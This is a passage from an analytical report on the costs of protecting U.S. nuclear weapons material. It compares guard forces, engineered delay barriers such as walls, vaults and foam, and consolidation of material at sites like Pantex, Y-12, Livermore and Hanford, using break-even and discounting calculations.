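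The witnesses disagreed about whether poor career prospects were driving officers away. Stumbo reported rising attrition, while Podonsky reported that it was well below the rate for related local jobs. GAO's preliminary data showed no general problem with either attrition or recruitment. The case for better careers in 2010 therefore depended less on a shortage of guards than on retaining officers whom the department had already paid to clear and train. Aloise said, "We've invested a lot of money in these people."

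### Overtime and fatigue

GAO, DOE's inspector general and the department's own inspectors all warned that long overtime after 2001 could tire protective forces, reduce their readiness and leave them less time for training.

Overtime was still part of the ordinary schedule in 2008. Five of the six sites listed four 12-hour days as a typical shift pattern. If officers worked that pattern every week, they were paid for 48 hours, and a site could run a round-the-clock post with about four people instead of five. GAO found that overtime could account for up to about half of the pay for hours worked. Routine overtime leaves a site less room for an emergency, which reduces some of the flexibility that makes officers attractive.

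### The 2007 strike at Pantex

The most serious objection to relying on armed officers is that they can go on strike. Guards went on strike at Los Alamos in 1989 and at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, in the 1990s. Guards at Pantex went on strike for 44 days in the spring of 2007.

The new combat model was one of the causes. Pantex's managers had classified every guard position as offensive, which could have disqualified a sizable number of officers. Podonsky later blamed a narrow reading of the policy. The new standard would also shorten officers' careers. The guards were asking for earlier and better retirement, but DOE had adopted a policy in 2006 to limit what it would owe for contractors' pensions and retirement health care.

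During the strike, POGO wrote to the Secretary of Energy that about 200 replacements were filling in for 537 officers. The replacements were security supervisors from other sites and federal agents from the transport program, working six 12-hour days a week. Y-12, where guards were already working more than 60 hours a week, sent 15 to 20 supervisors, and the supervisors who stayed behind worked more than 80 hours. POGO was pressing for a policy change and relied partly on unnamed sources, but its figure for the regular force is close to the 533 that GAO counted a year later.

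Neither POGO nor GAO estimated the cost of the replacement force. If 200 people worked 72 hours a week for the whole strike, they worked about 90,500 hours. At $47 an hour, the Pantex overtime rate after the 2001 attacks, that comes to a little over $4 million, before travel and lodging. The contractor also saved the strikers' wages, so the net cost may have been small, but rested, qualified people were scarce. Podonsky told a Senate committee during the strike that inspectors who visited on about the tenth to twelfth day were confident the material was protected, but that "beyond that, we become very concerned."

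The settlement let some officers meet the defensive standard, and DOE withdrew its 2006 pension policy. In 2009 NNSA's administrator cited the agency's replacement forces as proof that it could manage strikes. The claim has some merit, since Pantex stayed guarded for 44 days and officers, unlike walls, can be moved between sites in an emergency. But the replacements came from a small pool that other sites also needed. In 2010 union officials warned that three sites with a total of more than 1,500 officers could face strikes when their contracts all ended in 2012. GAO noted that differences in training and equipment made it hard for sites to reinforce one another.

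Later disputes at Pantex were smaller. The contractor fired 11 guards in January 2014, accusing them of calling in sick to avoid a drill, according to the Associated Press (2014). The union's president denied the accusation. Pantex has also announced a five-year agreement covering about 450 officers, so labor trouble is not inevitable.

Equipment does not remove the risk of a strike either, because alarms and cameras depend on technicians who can stop work. When Pantex workers other than the guards went on strike in 2015, POGO (2015) reported that managers had to fill in at the plant's fire department. A thick wall needs far less attention than alarms or cameras. During the 2007 strike, POGO wanted Pantex to halt operations and keep its weapons material in the vaults, where fewer guards could protect it.

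## The case for building delay so that fewer posts are needed

POGO wanted Pantex to leave its material in vaults during a strike, as an emergency measure. Security engineers at Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories favor a similar approach for normal operations. They argue that a wall can cost less over a building's life than the officers it replaces, and that it costs least when designers include it before construction starts.

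Whitehead and colleagues illustrate the argument with a power plant that needs ten fewer officers on each shift. They count three employees for each position, at $175,000 a year per employee, so the plant saves $210 million over 40 years before subtracting the cost of designing, building and maintaining the barriers.

This example makes two simplifications, one that understates the saving and one that overstates it. It assumes that three employees can fill a round-the-clock position, which would require each to work 56 hours a week. With five, the saving would be $350 million. The example also treats a dollar saved in the fortieth year as equal to a dollar spent on concrete today. Discounting, which gives money less weight the later it arrives, reduces the $350 million to about $202 million at 3 percent a year and $117 million at 7 percent. The original figure is therefore reasonable at a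 low discount rate, partly because the two simplifications happen to offset each other.

Labor makes up more than 60 percent of physical security spending at American power plants, and its share has risen since 2008, according to *Security by Design Economics Analysis for Advanced Reactors and Small Modular Reactors* (Middleton, Reyes and colleagues, 2021). Middleton and colleagues price a round-the-clock post at $450,000 a year, for five employees at $90,000 each. A post costs the same whatever the plant's output, so it adds more to the cost of each megawatt-hour at the small reactors that several companies now want to build. If a reactor runs 90 percent of the time, each post adds about 57 cents per megawatt-hour at a 100-megawatt reactor and about 6 cents at a 1,000-megawatt one.

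The case for building delay in early is mostly common sense. Thickening a wall at the design stage means ordering more concrete, but in a working plant it can also mean moving pipes, escorting construction crews and posting extra guards until the work is finished. In a project guide, the Department of Energy (2013) asks managers to settle security requirements early to avoid "scope creep". In *Security by Design*, Nelson, Jain and Huning (2023) add a problem specific to small reactors, which is that a developer may get a standard design approved years before anyone chooses a site. If a government waits until the plant is nearly ready to set its security requirements, the cheapest time to meet them has passed.

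It is harder to say how much a site saves by starting early. Nelson and colleagues draw the cost of meeting security requirements as a curve that rises through a plant's life, but they give no figures. Neither they nor Middleton and colleagues compare the cost of building a barrier early with the cost of building the same barrier late. The practice is also still developing, and the standards body ASTM is preparing a *New Guide for Security by Design in Advanced Nuclear Facilities*.

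### Types of engineered delay and their prices

Engineered delay barriers range from concrete blocks to machines that fill a room with fog. The 2006 prices in the table come from Whitehead and colleagues. The 2025 prices come from *Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025), a Sandia study of a hypothetical small reactor.

| Type | Function | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle barriers | Keep cars and trucks away from buildings | 2006: from $230 per foot of barrier; about $65,000 for one hydraulic wedge, installed. 2025: $150,000 for a wedge, $5,000 for a wall block |
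| Hardened walls and doors | Slow entry to a building or room; some walls have loose rock between two layers | No general price; depends on the building |
| Vaults | Enclose the material itself in a small, strong space | Usually part of the building's cost |
| Underground or earth-covered siting | Surrounds a building with soil and limits the ways in | Depends on the site and design |
| Dispensed foam | Blocks a space or entangles people and tools | 2006: $67 to $1,600 per cubic foot of foam |
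| Dispensed fog or slippery agents | Make it harder to see or keep one's footing | 2025: $4,500 per dispenser |
| Deployable barriers | Drop or spring into place when needed | 2006: from a few dollars to about $250,000 |

Simple barriers can be expensive in large numbers. In one of Evans and McCullough's designs, vehicle barriers account for about $2.5 million of the $6.7 million in security equipment, mostly because the design needs 384 wall blocks. Foam is practical mainly in small spaces. Filling a room of 4,000 cubic feet would cost between $268,000 and $6.4 million at the 2006 prices, and the controls for an activated system would cost extra.

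The wedge barrier's price rose from $65,000 to $150,000 between the two studies, while consumer prices rose by about 60 percent. The products may differ, but the comparison probably understates the increase, since only the earlier price includes installation. Evans and McCullough call all their prices hypothetical and leave out operation, maintenance and testing. Whitehead and colleagues put the usual total cost of one remotely activated system at several times the hardware price. Equipment prices are therefore useful for comparing products, but a site needs a full project estimate to decide whether a barrier is worth buying.

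### When a barrier pays for itself

A barrier pays for itself if its capital cost is less than the value today of the guard costs it avoids, after upkeep:

K < (N × F × c − u) × A.

Here K is the capital cost, N the number of posts the site can remove, F the staffing factor, c the yearly cost per officer and u the barrier's yearly upkeep. A is the annuity factor, the value today of receiving one dollar at the end of every year for n years. At a discount rate of r,

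A = (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>) ÷ r.

Over 30 years, the annuity factor A is 19.6 at 3 percent and 12.4 at 7 percent. At the full average of $313,000 per officer, one post with four officers costs $1.252 million a year. Multiplying that by A gives a break-even price of about $24.5 million at 3 percent or $15.5 million at 7 percent, before upkeep. The table repeats the calculation for two lower costs per officer.

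| Cost per officer | Yearly cost of four officers | Break-even price at 3 percent | Break-even price at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $313,000, NNSA's full average | $1,252,000 | $24.5 million | $15.5 million |
| $216,000, estimated pay and benefits | $864,000 | $16.9 million | $10.7 million |
| $100,000, a cheaper private force | $400,000 | $7.8 million | $5.0 million |

The first row overstates what most sites would save, because shared costs such as the shooting range remain after a single post closes. Using the full cost of a post and a 3 percent discount rate, a $20 million barrier appears to produce a net saving of $4.5 million. If the site actually saves only pay and benefits, the same barrier loses about $3 million.

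Upkeep also has a large effect on the break-even price. Middleton and colleagues assume that security electronics cost 10 percent of their purchase price to maintain each year. With savings of $864,000 a year and a 3 percent discount rate, that upkeep lowers the break-even price from $16.9 million to $5.7 million. If a plain concrete wall needs only 1 percent a year, its break-even price is $14.2 million. A site can therefore justify paying more than twice as much for the wall as for electronics that replace the same post.

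The case for barriers is stronger if officers' pay grows faster than other prices. If it grows 1 percent a year faster, the $16.9 million rises to $19.2 million. NNSA's transport agents have recently had much larger increases, but there is no guarantee that these will continue for 30 years.

The most uncertain number in the formula is N. It counts only posts that the site can remove while remaining as well protected as before, and whether headcount really falls after such projects needs separate evidence. N must also be a whole number, so a barrier that does nine-tenths of a post's work saves nothing if someone still has to stand there, and two such barriers may be worth buying only as a pair. An officer who also searches bags or checks alarms is hard to replace because someone must still do those tasks.

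A quick payback is still possible where a post exists only to guard a door. Whitehead and colleagues describe a reinforced entrance, called Silent Defender, that is supposed to replace a stationary guard. They say it can pay for itself in less than a year, depending on the application, but they give no price. By their figures, a post takes three employees at $175,000 each, so an entrance that replaced one post would have to cost less than $525,000 to pay for itself that quickly. The contact they list for the product worked at a power company, and the payback claim reads more like marketing than a measured result.

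### How the national laboratories cost security by design

The break-even rule compares one barrier with the posts it replaces, but designers of a new plant have to choose among many combinations of equipment and guards. Sandia, Idaho and Oak Ridge National Laboratories developed a method for making that choice, and Middleton and colleagues applied it to a hypothetical 100-megawatt reactor costing $500 million.

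Five packages of equipment and 14 levels of guard force, from none to ten guards on duty, gave 70 combinations. A simulation estimated the probability of interruption for each. A second model calculated the plant's net present value, which is its revenue over 30 years of operation minus its costs, with later money discounted. A designer can discard any combination that another beats on both security and value. The remaining combinations form a Pareto frontier, on which more security always means less value. The best choice is the most valuable combination that meets the regulator's minimum.

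Middleton and colleagues used a 90 percent probability of interruption as that minimum. Assuming the plant could raise all its money at 5 percent, they found that the best choice was the third package with two guards always on duty. The equipment cost about $1.6 million and consisted of a fence, badge readers, X-ray machines and door sensors. Increasing the guards on duty from two to six reduced the plant's value by $24.1 million, or about $6 million per extra post. The break-even rule gives $6.9 million for a $450,000 post at 5 percent, so the two methods roughly agree, although the plant model also includes taxes, construction time and rising costs.

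Adding more equipment was not cost-effective either. The fourth package added $0.8 million of perimeter detection, and the fifth added another $27.5 million of buried vibration cables, alarms and lights. The fifth package would also have cost $2.8 million a year to maintain, as much as six of the study's guard posts.

These results support the method more than they support building walls. The fence was the only item in the five packages meant mainly to cause delay, so the study did not test whether a vault or a thick door could replace a guard. It also measured only interruption, so a designer would need to account for the probability of neutralization before deciding how many guards to use.

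Financing changed the results far more than security did. With debt at 8 percent and investors requiring 12 percent, the plant lost value under all 70 combinations. The study was an interim report with invented inputs, and its next planned step was a trial with a reactor company.

In a newer comparison, Evans and McCullough priced the security equipment for two versions of a small reactor at $6.0 million and $6.7 million. The $6.0 million version relies on more delay, including reinforced concrete that they did not price, and needs 76 security staff, while the other needs 48. Without that price, nobody can calculate what the extra delay cost or whether any saving in guards would have justified it.

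### The uranium storage building at Y-12

Auditors compared two designs for the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility at Y-12. DOE decided in 1998 that it needed a new store for the plant's uranium. The original design was a concrete bunker with earth on top and against three sides. DOE's Office of Inspector General says it was patterned on a building at another site. NNSA later adopted an above-ground design without the earth, which it expected to have lower lifetime costs, better and more adaptable security, and less risk that the foundations would delay construction.

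The auditors disagreed about the costs. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Design of the Uranium Storage Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2004), the above-ground building would be 75 percent larger and cost at least $25 million more to build. The extra cost included $10 million for specialty items, almost $8 million for additional concrete and almost $6 million for foundations. The remaining $1 million or more was for heating, wiring, pipes and fire protection.

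The above-ground design would also need up to four times as many security staff. The auditors estimated the extra cost at up to $3.6 million a year, or $177 million over 50 years. Discounting reduces the 50-year total to about $93 million at 3 percent or $50 million at 7 percent. If quadrupling the staff adds $3.6 million a year, guarding the earth-covered building would have cost about $1.2 million a year, roughly the cost of one post at NNSA today.

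On these figures, the earth-covered design was cheaper both to build and to guard, so NNSA faced no trade-off between the two, and that design would have been the better buy at any discount rate. The building shows how much a layout can affect staffing, but it is a poor test of whether a site should pay extra for delay. A 2001 Sandia review had judged both designs adequate. The above-ground plan relied on adding officers in proportion to any increase in the threat, so an increase would have widened the difference in running costs.

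NNSA's managers agreed to review the decision before any major earth-moving, but they rejected the $25 million estimate and expected to keep the above-ground design, and they did keep it. They may have had reasons that the audit did not capture, since the auditors had to adjust a 1999 estimate to compare it with one from 2003. The auditors' criticism of the process is harder to dismiss. In June 2001, the contractor compared lifetime costs on the assumption that the above-ground building would cost $144 million. Within months the contractor knew that the building would cost much more, but nobody updated the comparison, and the design went through eight major revisions.

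The building came online in 2010, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Transforming Y-12*. A Department of Energy list of completed projects (2011) gives its cost as $251.2 million, 74 percent above the 2001 assumption, and marks the project as unsuccessful. That figure may be an approved budget, and the final cost may have been higher. The $3.6 million for guards was a forecast made six years before the building opened, so it does not show what Y-12 has spent.

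In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, the Project On Government Oversight also recommended one earth-covered or underground building at Y-12 instead of two above-ground ones. It estimated savings of $1.2 billion to $1.67 billion, but only part of that reflects the choice of building, because the estimate also covered a faster program to dilute surplus uranium.

Evans and McCullough reached a different conclusion about small reactors. They recommend placing as little as possible below ground because above-ground designs can provide comparable security for less money. The two findings are compatible because soil can be a cheaper barrier for a storage bunker than for a reactor. Heaping earth over a bunker avoids much of the digging that an underground reactor needs, and a bunker has less equipment for people to reach and maintain.

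### Paying first and saving later

The main practical objection to barriers is that a site must pay for them years before they save any money. This matters more to companies than to governments, because businesses usually require a return of 8 to 15 percent, as Middleton and colleagues note. At 12 percent, avoiding a post that costs $450,000 a year for 30 years is worth $3.6 million today, about half its value at 5 percent. A company may therefore be sensible to keep its guards and spend its capital elsewhere, even where a government would build the barrier.

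Construction time reduces a barrier's value further. If a site pays for a barrier now but needs four years to finish it, the break-even price falls from $16.9 million to about $15 million at a 3 percent discount rate, and from $10.7 million to $8.2 million at 7 percent. The site also keeps paying the officers during construction.

Separate budgets can lead to bad decisions even when the lifetime costs are clear. NNSA's production program pays for buildings such as the Uranium Processing Facility, while its security program pays for guards. A production manager can therefore remove a thick wall to meet a construction budget without paying for the officers who replace it. A security manager may also ask for an expensive wall that another program will buy. The inspector general's recommendation to compare both designs at Y-12 over their whole life addresses this problem, provided that someone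 with authority over both budgets makes the decision.

Overruns are a more serious objection. In an extreme case, the estimate for Y-12's Uranium Processing Facility rose from $600 million to $11.6 billion by 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estimate for uranium facility goes from $600 million to $11.6 billion* (2013). A design with a roof 13 feet too low for the equipment added $540 million. GAO also found that the department had expected much more annual funding than Congress was likely to provide, and that a longer schedule would raise the cost.

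In 2010 NNSA expected the building to cost up to $3.5 billion and save over $200 million a year in operations, security and maintenance, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010). At 3 percent over 50 years, savings of $200 million a year are worth about $5.1 billion, which would have covered the 2010 estimate but is only about half of the current $10.35 billion. Raising the savings by 50 percent for inflation since 2010 brings them to $7.7 billion, still less than the current estimate. The weapons program needs the building for other reasons, and the roof error had nothing to do with security. But the example shows the risk of using expected guard savings to justify a large, complicated building whose price is still uncertain.

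A separate, simpler barrier carries less of this risk, and a site can allow for some overrun by requiring a margin between the estimated cost and the break-even price. Suppose a barrier saves $864,000 a year for 30 years, which makes its break-even price $10.7 million at a 7 percent discount rate. If the estimate is $5 million, the cost can double and the barrier still pays for itself, but an overrun of little more than 7 percent on a $10 million estimate would eliminate the gain.

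Threats and missions may also change before the barrier has saved enough to cover its cost. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that a change makes the barrier useless, the annuity factor at a 3 percent discount rate falls from 19.6 to 13.5, and the break-even price falls from $16.9 million to $11.7 million. Such a change matters most if it comes early. At a 7 percent discount rate, the first ten years provide 57 percent of the value of 30 years of savings, so a barrier that becomes useless in its twenty-fifth year has already provided most of that value.

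Whitehead and colleagues suggest designing a building so that later upgrades are cheap. Designers can leave spare channels for cables and space for more barriers, then test the plan against a stronger threat than the official one. They can leave out any upgrade needed to meet that threat if it would be easy to add later, but if adding it would be expensive, they should look for a change to the original design that makes it easier.

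Suppose that leaving room for an upgrade costs $300,000 today and would save $3 million if the site needed the upgrade in 15 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, leaving the room is worth the cost if the chance of needing the upgrade is above about 16 percent. At 7 percent, that threshold rises to about 28 percent. Small reactors are less able to put off this decision. Nelson and colleagues warn that a compact plant may have no space for the upgrades it needs later in a life of 40 years or more, and too little income to pay for extra guards instead.

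## The case for fewer sites and smaller high-security areas

Moving plutonium or uranium out of a building can remove the need for nearly all of the officers around it, along with the barriers and any later upgrades, whereas a barrier can replace only some of the officers. POGO, GAO and NNSA itself have supported keeping such material in fewer places. Within a site, a smaller fenced area also needs fewer sensors and patrols.

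### Why the number of sites matters more than the amount of material

Every site with Category I material, whether it has one vault or three, needs staffed gates, people watching alarms, patrols, and enough responders to defeat the attackers in the design basis threat. It also needs a shooting range, instructors and regular exercises. A second vault adds a few posts if it is inside the same fence, but a second site needs all of these again.

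The protection rules add to this effect because they are based on thresholds. A site that ships out 900 of its 1,000 kilograms of plutonium still has 50 times the Category I minimum, so it stays in the top category. It gets most of the saving only when it removes the last few kilograms.

Suppose that each of two sites needs 20 round-the-clock posts however much material it stores, plus two for each vault. With one vault each, they need 44 posts between them, and would still need 44 if both halved their stock. If the first site takes over the second site's material and builds a second vault for it, 24 posts are enough. At NNSA's full average cost, with four officers to a post, eliminating the other 20 posts saves about $25 million a year. The full average applies because the second site can also close its firing range and armory.

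Savannah River shows how little the amount of material stored can matter. The Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision* (2007) approved adding 2,511 containers of surplus plutonium to the roughly 2,800 already in the site's K-Area store. This increase of about 90 percent required no physical changes to the storage building. However, safety rules on spacing cap the number of containers, and the decision includes no estimate of how many extra guards, if any, the site would need.

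The size of a protected area affects cost less than the number of sites does. Halving an area without changing its shape shortens the fence by only 29 percent. The cost of fence sensors and cameras depends mostly on the fence's length, and a smaller area still needs at least one gate and somebody to answer alarms.

### POGO's estimates

In 2005, the Project On Government Oversight counted 13 DOE laboratories and plants with weapons-usable material. It estimated that disposing of the surplus and consolidating the rest would save nearly $3 billion over three years. It also wanted DOE to spend more at some sites, which the table shows as negative savings.

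| Site | POGO's estimated saving (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Y-12 | 1,200 to 1,670 |
| Savannah River | 460 |
| Livermore | 375 to 385 |
| Technical Area 18, Los Alamos | 370 |
| Hanford | 295 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 290 |
| Sandia | 275 |
| Pantex | 140 |
| Argonne West, Idaho | 75 |
| Underground store, Idaho | −150 |
| Device Assembly Facility, Nevada | −90 |
| Two commercial plants that make naval fuel | −360 |
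| Net total | 2,880 to 3,360 |

The lower total matches POGO's headline figure. Y-12 accounts for more than 40 percent of it, and only part of that share comes from consolidation. POGO wanted DOE to empty five sites immediately: Livermore, Oak Ridge, Sandia, Hanford and Technical Area 18, a site for nuclear experiments at Los Alamos. Together, these five account for about $1.6 billion.

The Livermore estimate looks high compared with a later one from the same group. In 2008, the Project On Government Oversight estimated that security at the laboratory cost about $80 million a year and attributed roughly $40 million of that to the high-security material. Over three years that comes to about $120 million, less than a third of the 2005 figure.

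Upgrades probably explain most of the gap. In 2005, sites were preparing for a much tougher design basis threat, and a site without the material would not need to meet it. The Department of Energy's figures for Hanford fit this explanation. The department expected moving the material to avoid about $200 million in upgrades and tens of millions of dollars a year in security and monitoring. If the annual savings were $32 million, the upgrades and three years of savings would total almost exactly POGO's $295 million.

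However, avoiding upgrades saves money only if the site would otherwise have bought them, and in 2008 DOE relaxed the threat that sites had to plan for. The $40 million a year at Livermore is therefore a better guide to the value of consolidation than the three-year totals, because DOE was already spending that money.

### From seven sites to five

In October 2006, Congress passed a law requiring DOE to plan for consolidation, with the goal of removing Category I and II material from the national security laboratories by March 2012. NNSA (2008) proposed a narrower plan that would reduce the number of its sites with such material from seven to five by clearing Sandia and Livermore. Los Alamos, Pantex, Y-12, Savannah River and the Nevada Test Site would keep theirs.

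NNSA did not propose to close any site. It planned to make Los Alamos, one of the laboratories covered by the law's goal, the center for plutonium research and manufacturing. The plan removed two sets of fixed costs and left five in place. It also aimed to shrink the floor space used for nuclear material at the remaining sites by 2017. POGO wanted to go further and eventually empty Savannah River as well.

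### Sandia, 2008

Sandia finished first, in February 2008, seven months ahead of schedule. NNSA's *First Phase of Nuclear Material Consolidation Complete* (2008) lists the difficulties of moving nuclear material: certifying the packaging, meeting safety and environmental laws, arranging space with the receiving sites, and protecting each shipment.

The laboratory later reduced its guard operation, closing security posts and disposing of surplus weapons and equipment, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Removal of Categories I and II Special Nuclear Material*. This confirms the direction of POGO's $275 million forecast, but the inspectors' summary doesn't include the number of posts or a dollar figure, so it can't be used to check the forecast's size.

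The inspectors also noted that officials had placed the remaining highly enriched uranium in Category III by a method that DOE's directives did not yet cover, and they asked the department to formalize that method. The category determines how large a guard force the site has to pay for.

### Livermore, 2012

Removing the material from Livermore took longer. In *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, Riley (2013) describes a five-year campaign to process, package and ship about 1,700 items. Six other sites took the material, most of which went to Savannah River, and each had its own requirements for stabilizing and packaging it. The laboratory had to set up a workshop to maintain shipping containers, and after the last shipment it still expected to spend several years processing the waste.

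POGO thought Livermore could finish by early 2009 and calculated that waiting until the end of 2012 would cost $160 million. It quoted a laboratory spokesman who said that 80 percent of the plutonium was surplus and had been boxed for shipment for 12 years. Riley reports that almost every item needed processing before shipment. The spokesman may have been measuring plutonium by weight while Riley was counting items, since a few large boxes can hold most of the plutonium while hundreds of small items require most of the work. Either way, the guards must stay until the last items are gone, and Riley writes that even the 2012 deadline "stretched" the laboratory's capabilities.

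By May 2012, about 94 percent of the material had left Livermore, but the laboratory was still paying to keep its full guard force. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) describes retention bonuses of $50,000 for each eligible officer who stayed to the end. The laboratory expected to pay about $15.2 million, which implies around 300 officers. NNSA also authorized a further 12 months, until September 2013, to help the officers move to other jobs.

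In its formal decision in 2008, NNSA estimated the saving at about $30 million a year. When the last material left, it announced savings of about $40 million a year, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post. If the laboratory kept every affected officer on the payroll for the whole transition year, that and the bonuses would have used up 16 to 18 months of the expected savings.

Neither the inspector general nor NNSA gave a price for the packaging and transport. If that work had cost a hypothetical $20 million a year for five years, the whole move would have cost about $155 million, and savings of $40 million a year would have repaid it in about four years. Consolidation could therefore pay for itself even if the move cost much more than estimated, provided that the yearly savings are real.

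There is little evidence about that yearly saving. The $40 million was a projection, and the announcement did not include guard numbers from before and after the change. GAO found in 2014 that NNSA had little quantifiable data on the benefits of its wider security reforms. Headquarters reviewers had recommended cuts worth up to $53 million, but the sites did not make all of them. Livermore is a stronger case than those reforms because it no longer holds the material that required the larger force. But the exact saving is still unknown, and by POGO's figures about half of the security bill would have remained.

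### Hanford and Savannah River

Hanford had nearly 20 tons of plutonium-bearing material in more than 8,000 containers, according to its cleanup contractor, CH2M HILL Plateau Remediation Company. Workers had stabilized and repackaged it by 2004. Some of it was waste, and the rest went into about 2,300 containers, which reached Savannah River by May 2009. A small amount of reactor fuel had left the plant by November 2009.

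Cary (2009), in *Ex-high security plutonium plant open to guests*, found that the plant no longer had armed guards. Workers had also removed the X-ray machines and metal detectors from the entrance, but the double fence was still standing.

Hanford as a whole still needs a large guard force, and it requested $66.0 million for guards for 2027, 18 years after the plutonium left. How much Hanford saved is unclear without a comparable figure from before the move. But a site can still have substantial guard costs after its top-category material is gone, so a forecast of savings should subtract those remaining costs.

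There were also costs at Savannah River, where DOE opened a facility to inspect plutonium containers in June 2007 and planned a larger one for 2010. DOE had chosen to build both before it approved the Hanford move, partly for plutonium already at the site, so only some of their cost is due to the plutonium from Hanford. NNSA's guarded trucks carried the containers, and DOE did not publish a separate cost for the trips.

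NNSA also faced a penalty in South Carolina, separate from the cost of guards. Starting in 2016, federal law entitles the state to $1 million a day for the first 100 days of each year in which NNSA fails to remove plutonium as required, according to ExchangeMonitor. After settlement talks collapsed, ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 32* reported that the state had claimed $200 million for 2016 and 2017. The penalty of $100 million a year is two and a half times the saving that NNSA projected at Livermore.

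NNSA incurred the penalty by failing to process or remove the plutonium on time, so consolidation alone did not cause it. But a state that agrees to take material from several others will probably want an enforceable deadline. In a separate case, a court ordered NNSA to remove one metric ton of plutonium from South Carolina. The agency sent half to Nevada and planned to send the rest to Pantex, so it had to pay to move some of the plutonium again.

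### Shrinking the protected area at Y-12

Y-12 kept its uranium but shrank the protected area around it. The West End Protected Area Reduction project removed about 70 of the area's roughly 150 acres. It built a new entrance for people and vehicles, installed six new sections of sensor-equipped fence and refurbished three old ones.

The West End Protected Area Reduction project at Y-12 was once part of the Uranium Processing Facility project. NNSA had apparently put it on hold by March 2014, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12* (2014), and the Trump administration requested no money for it in a later year, Oak Ridge Today reported. Construction did not begin until April 2021. NNSA's *West End Protected Area Reduction project at Y-12 breaks ground* (2021) gives the announced cost and completion date.

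| Stage | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start of construction, 2021 | $159.9 million | July 2025 |
| Revised plan, February 2024 | $265 million | April 2028 |
| Outcome | about $260 million | June 2026 |

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) attributes the revision to late utility work that delayed site access, a subcontractor that officials said had defaulted, and poor initial planning that led to major design changes. Workers later found mercury in the ground, and a broken water main washed away part of the site preparation. GAO reported that the project might need another revision, but the project finished almost two years ahead of the revised date. That was still 11 months later, and for about 63 percent more money, than first planned.

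NNSA (2026) projects savings of $300 million to $500 million and attributes them to cheaper demolition. Cleanup crews will no longer need special security clearances to work on the old buildings that are now outside the fence. A DOE cleanup manager predicted that better access would reduce cleanup costs by as much as 40 percent (Y-12 National Security Complex, *Major project begins at Y-12 to shrink high-security footprint*, 2021). If that prediction is right and the entire saving comes from demolition, demolition would have cost at least $750 million to $1.25 billion without the project.

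The site's contractor also expects lower operating costs, which ExchangeMonitor's *Construction concludes at Y-12 building to reduce high-security zone* (2026) includes in its explanation of the savings. None of these accounts gives the number of posts removed or guard hours saved, so the project is only weak evidence of what high-security space costs to guard, though it is good evidence that such space is expensive to work in.

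Subtracting the $260 million cost from the savings leaves a net benefit of $40 million to $240 million, but demolition will take years. If the savings arrive evenly over 20 years, they are worth $223 million to $372 million today at a 3 percent discount rate, and $159 million to $265 million at 7 percent. At the higher rate, the top estimate exceeds the cost by only $5 million.

At a 3 percent discount rate, the low estimate falls about $37 million short of the project's cost. Removing three guard posts would cover the gap, since each post removed for 30 years saves $16.9 million in pay and benefits. To recover its full cost through guard reductions alone, the project would need to remove 16 posts at 3 percent or 25 at 7 percent. Some of the $260 million also replaced aging equipment that Y-12 would have had to renew anyway, so the case for the project is somewhat better than these figures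 suggest.

NNSA's security program managed the project, but DOE's cleanup office will receive part of the benefit. A security manager who counted only guard savings might have rejected the project.

### The risk of putting more material in one place

Critics of consolidation object that a single successful attack, fire or long shutdown could affect much more material. How much this matters depends on the kind of loss. Suppose each of two sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing everything it stores. Merging them halves the chance of a disaster but doubles its size, so the average loss stays the same. If part of the savings goes toward better protection, the average loss falls.

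Theft is different because the harm does not grow in proportion to the stock. A thief who takes enough for one weapon causes the same danger whether the vault holds one ton or ten. Fewer sites mean fewer places where a theft could happen, as long as the remaining ones are at least as well protected. The objection is stronger for production. If only one plant does a certain kind of work, a closure stops that work entirely.

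Labor disputes raise a similar problem. Each site that gives up its armed force leaves fewer trained people to fill in during a strike like the one at Pantex, and a strike at one of the remaining sites affects more material.

Safety is a reason to consolidate, at least for surplus plutonium. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, told Congress in 2007 that putting the plutonium in a single robust building was "logical from a safety perspective".

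### The risk of moving it

Consolidation reduces a permanent risk but adds a temporary one, because material is outside its vault while it travels. For a larger shipping program than the one it approved in 2007, DOE estimated that routine transport would cause about 0.03 cancer deaths among transport workers and 0.04 among the public, with another 0.02 deaths from vehicle emissions. These add up to less than a one in ten chance of a single death. The earlier shipments from Rocky Flats to Savannah River had no accidents.

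These estimates do not cover theft, and DOE did not publish a comparable figure for it. The risk of a move is easiest to justify when the destination is permanent. If politics, a court order or a change of mission forces another move, DOE has to take the risk and pay for the escort again.

### Effects on research

Livermore's scientists still work with plutonium, but they now do the high-security work at Los Alamos, in Nevada or in Idaho. Riley lists more than a dozen programs that still needed nuclear material, including studies of how plutonium ages. The laboratory trained staff to work at the other sites and kept smaller quantities at Livermore. It divided its buildings into six areas with separate limits, and a committee checks each proposed transfer against those limits.

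Riley reported that this arrangement had worked for about ten months. POGO had argued that scientists could easily take the one-hour flight to Nevada, as they had during nuclear testing. Even 1,000 trips a year at an assumed $3,000 each would cost only $3 million, against a projected saving of $40 million. The costs of the scientists' lost time and of waiting for space in someone else's building are harder to estimate, and a working paper by the laboratory that made the change may not cover them in detail.

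Los Alamos had a more disruptive experience with Technical Area 18. DOE decided to move the site's experiments to Nevada, but in 2005 the facilities to continue them there did not yet exist. *Recent experiences re-categorizing former nuclear facilities, Sandia NL and Los Alamos NL* (Beckman, James and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experiments resumed after a long redesign of the machines and a lengthy review of their readiness. POGO's $370 million estimate for the site should be reduced by the cost of that interruption, which nobody has estimated.

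Besides weapons material, the old site held over 350,000 pounds of beryllium and 106,000 pounds of lead, and NNSA had to extend a one-year deadline for removing natural and depleted uranium. The cleanup still had to be funded, but none of these other materials needed a Category I guard force, so the security savings could begin before it ended.

### New plutonium work

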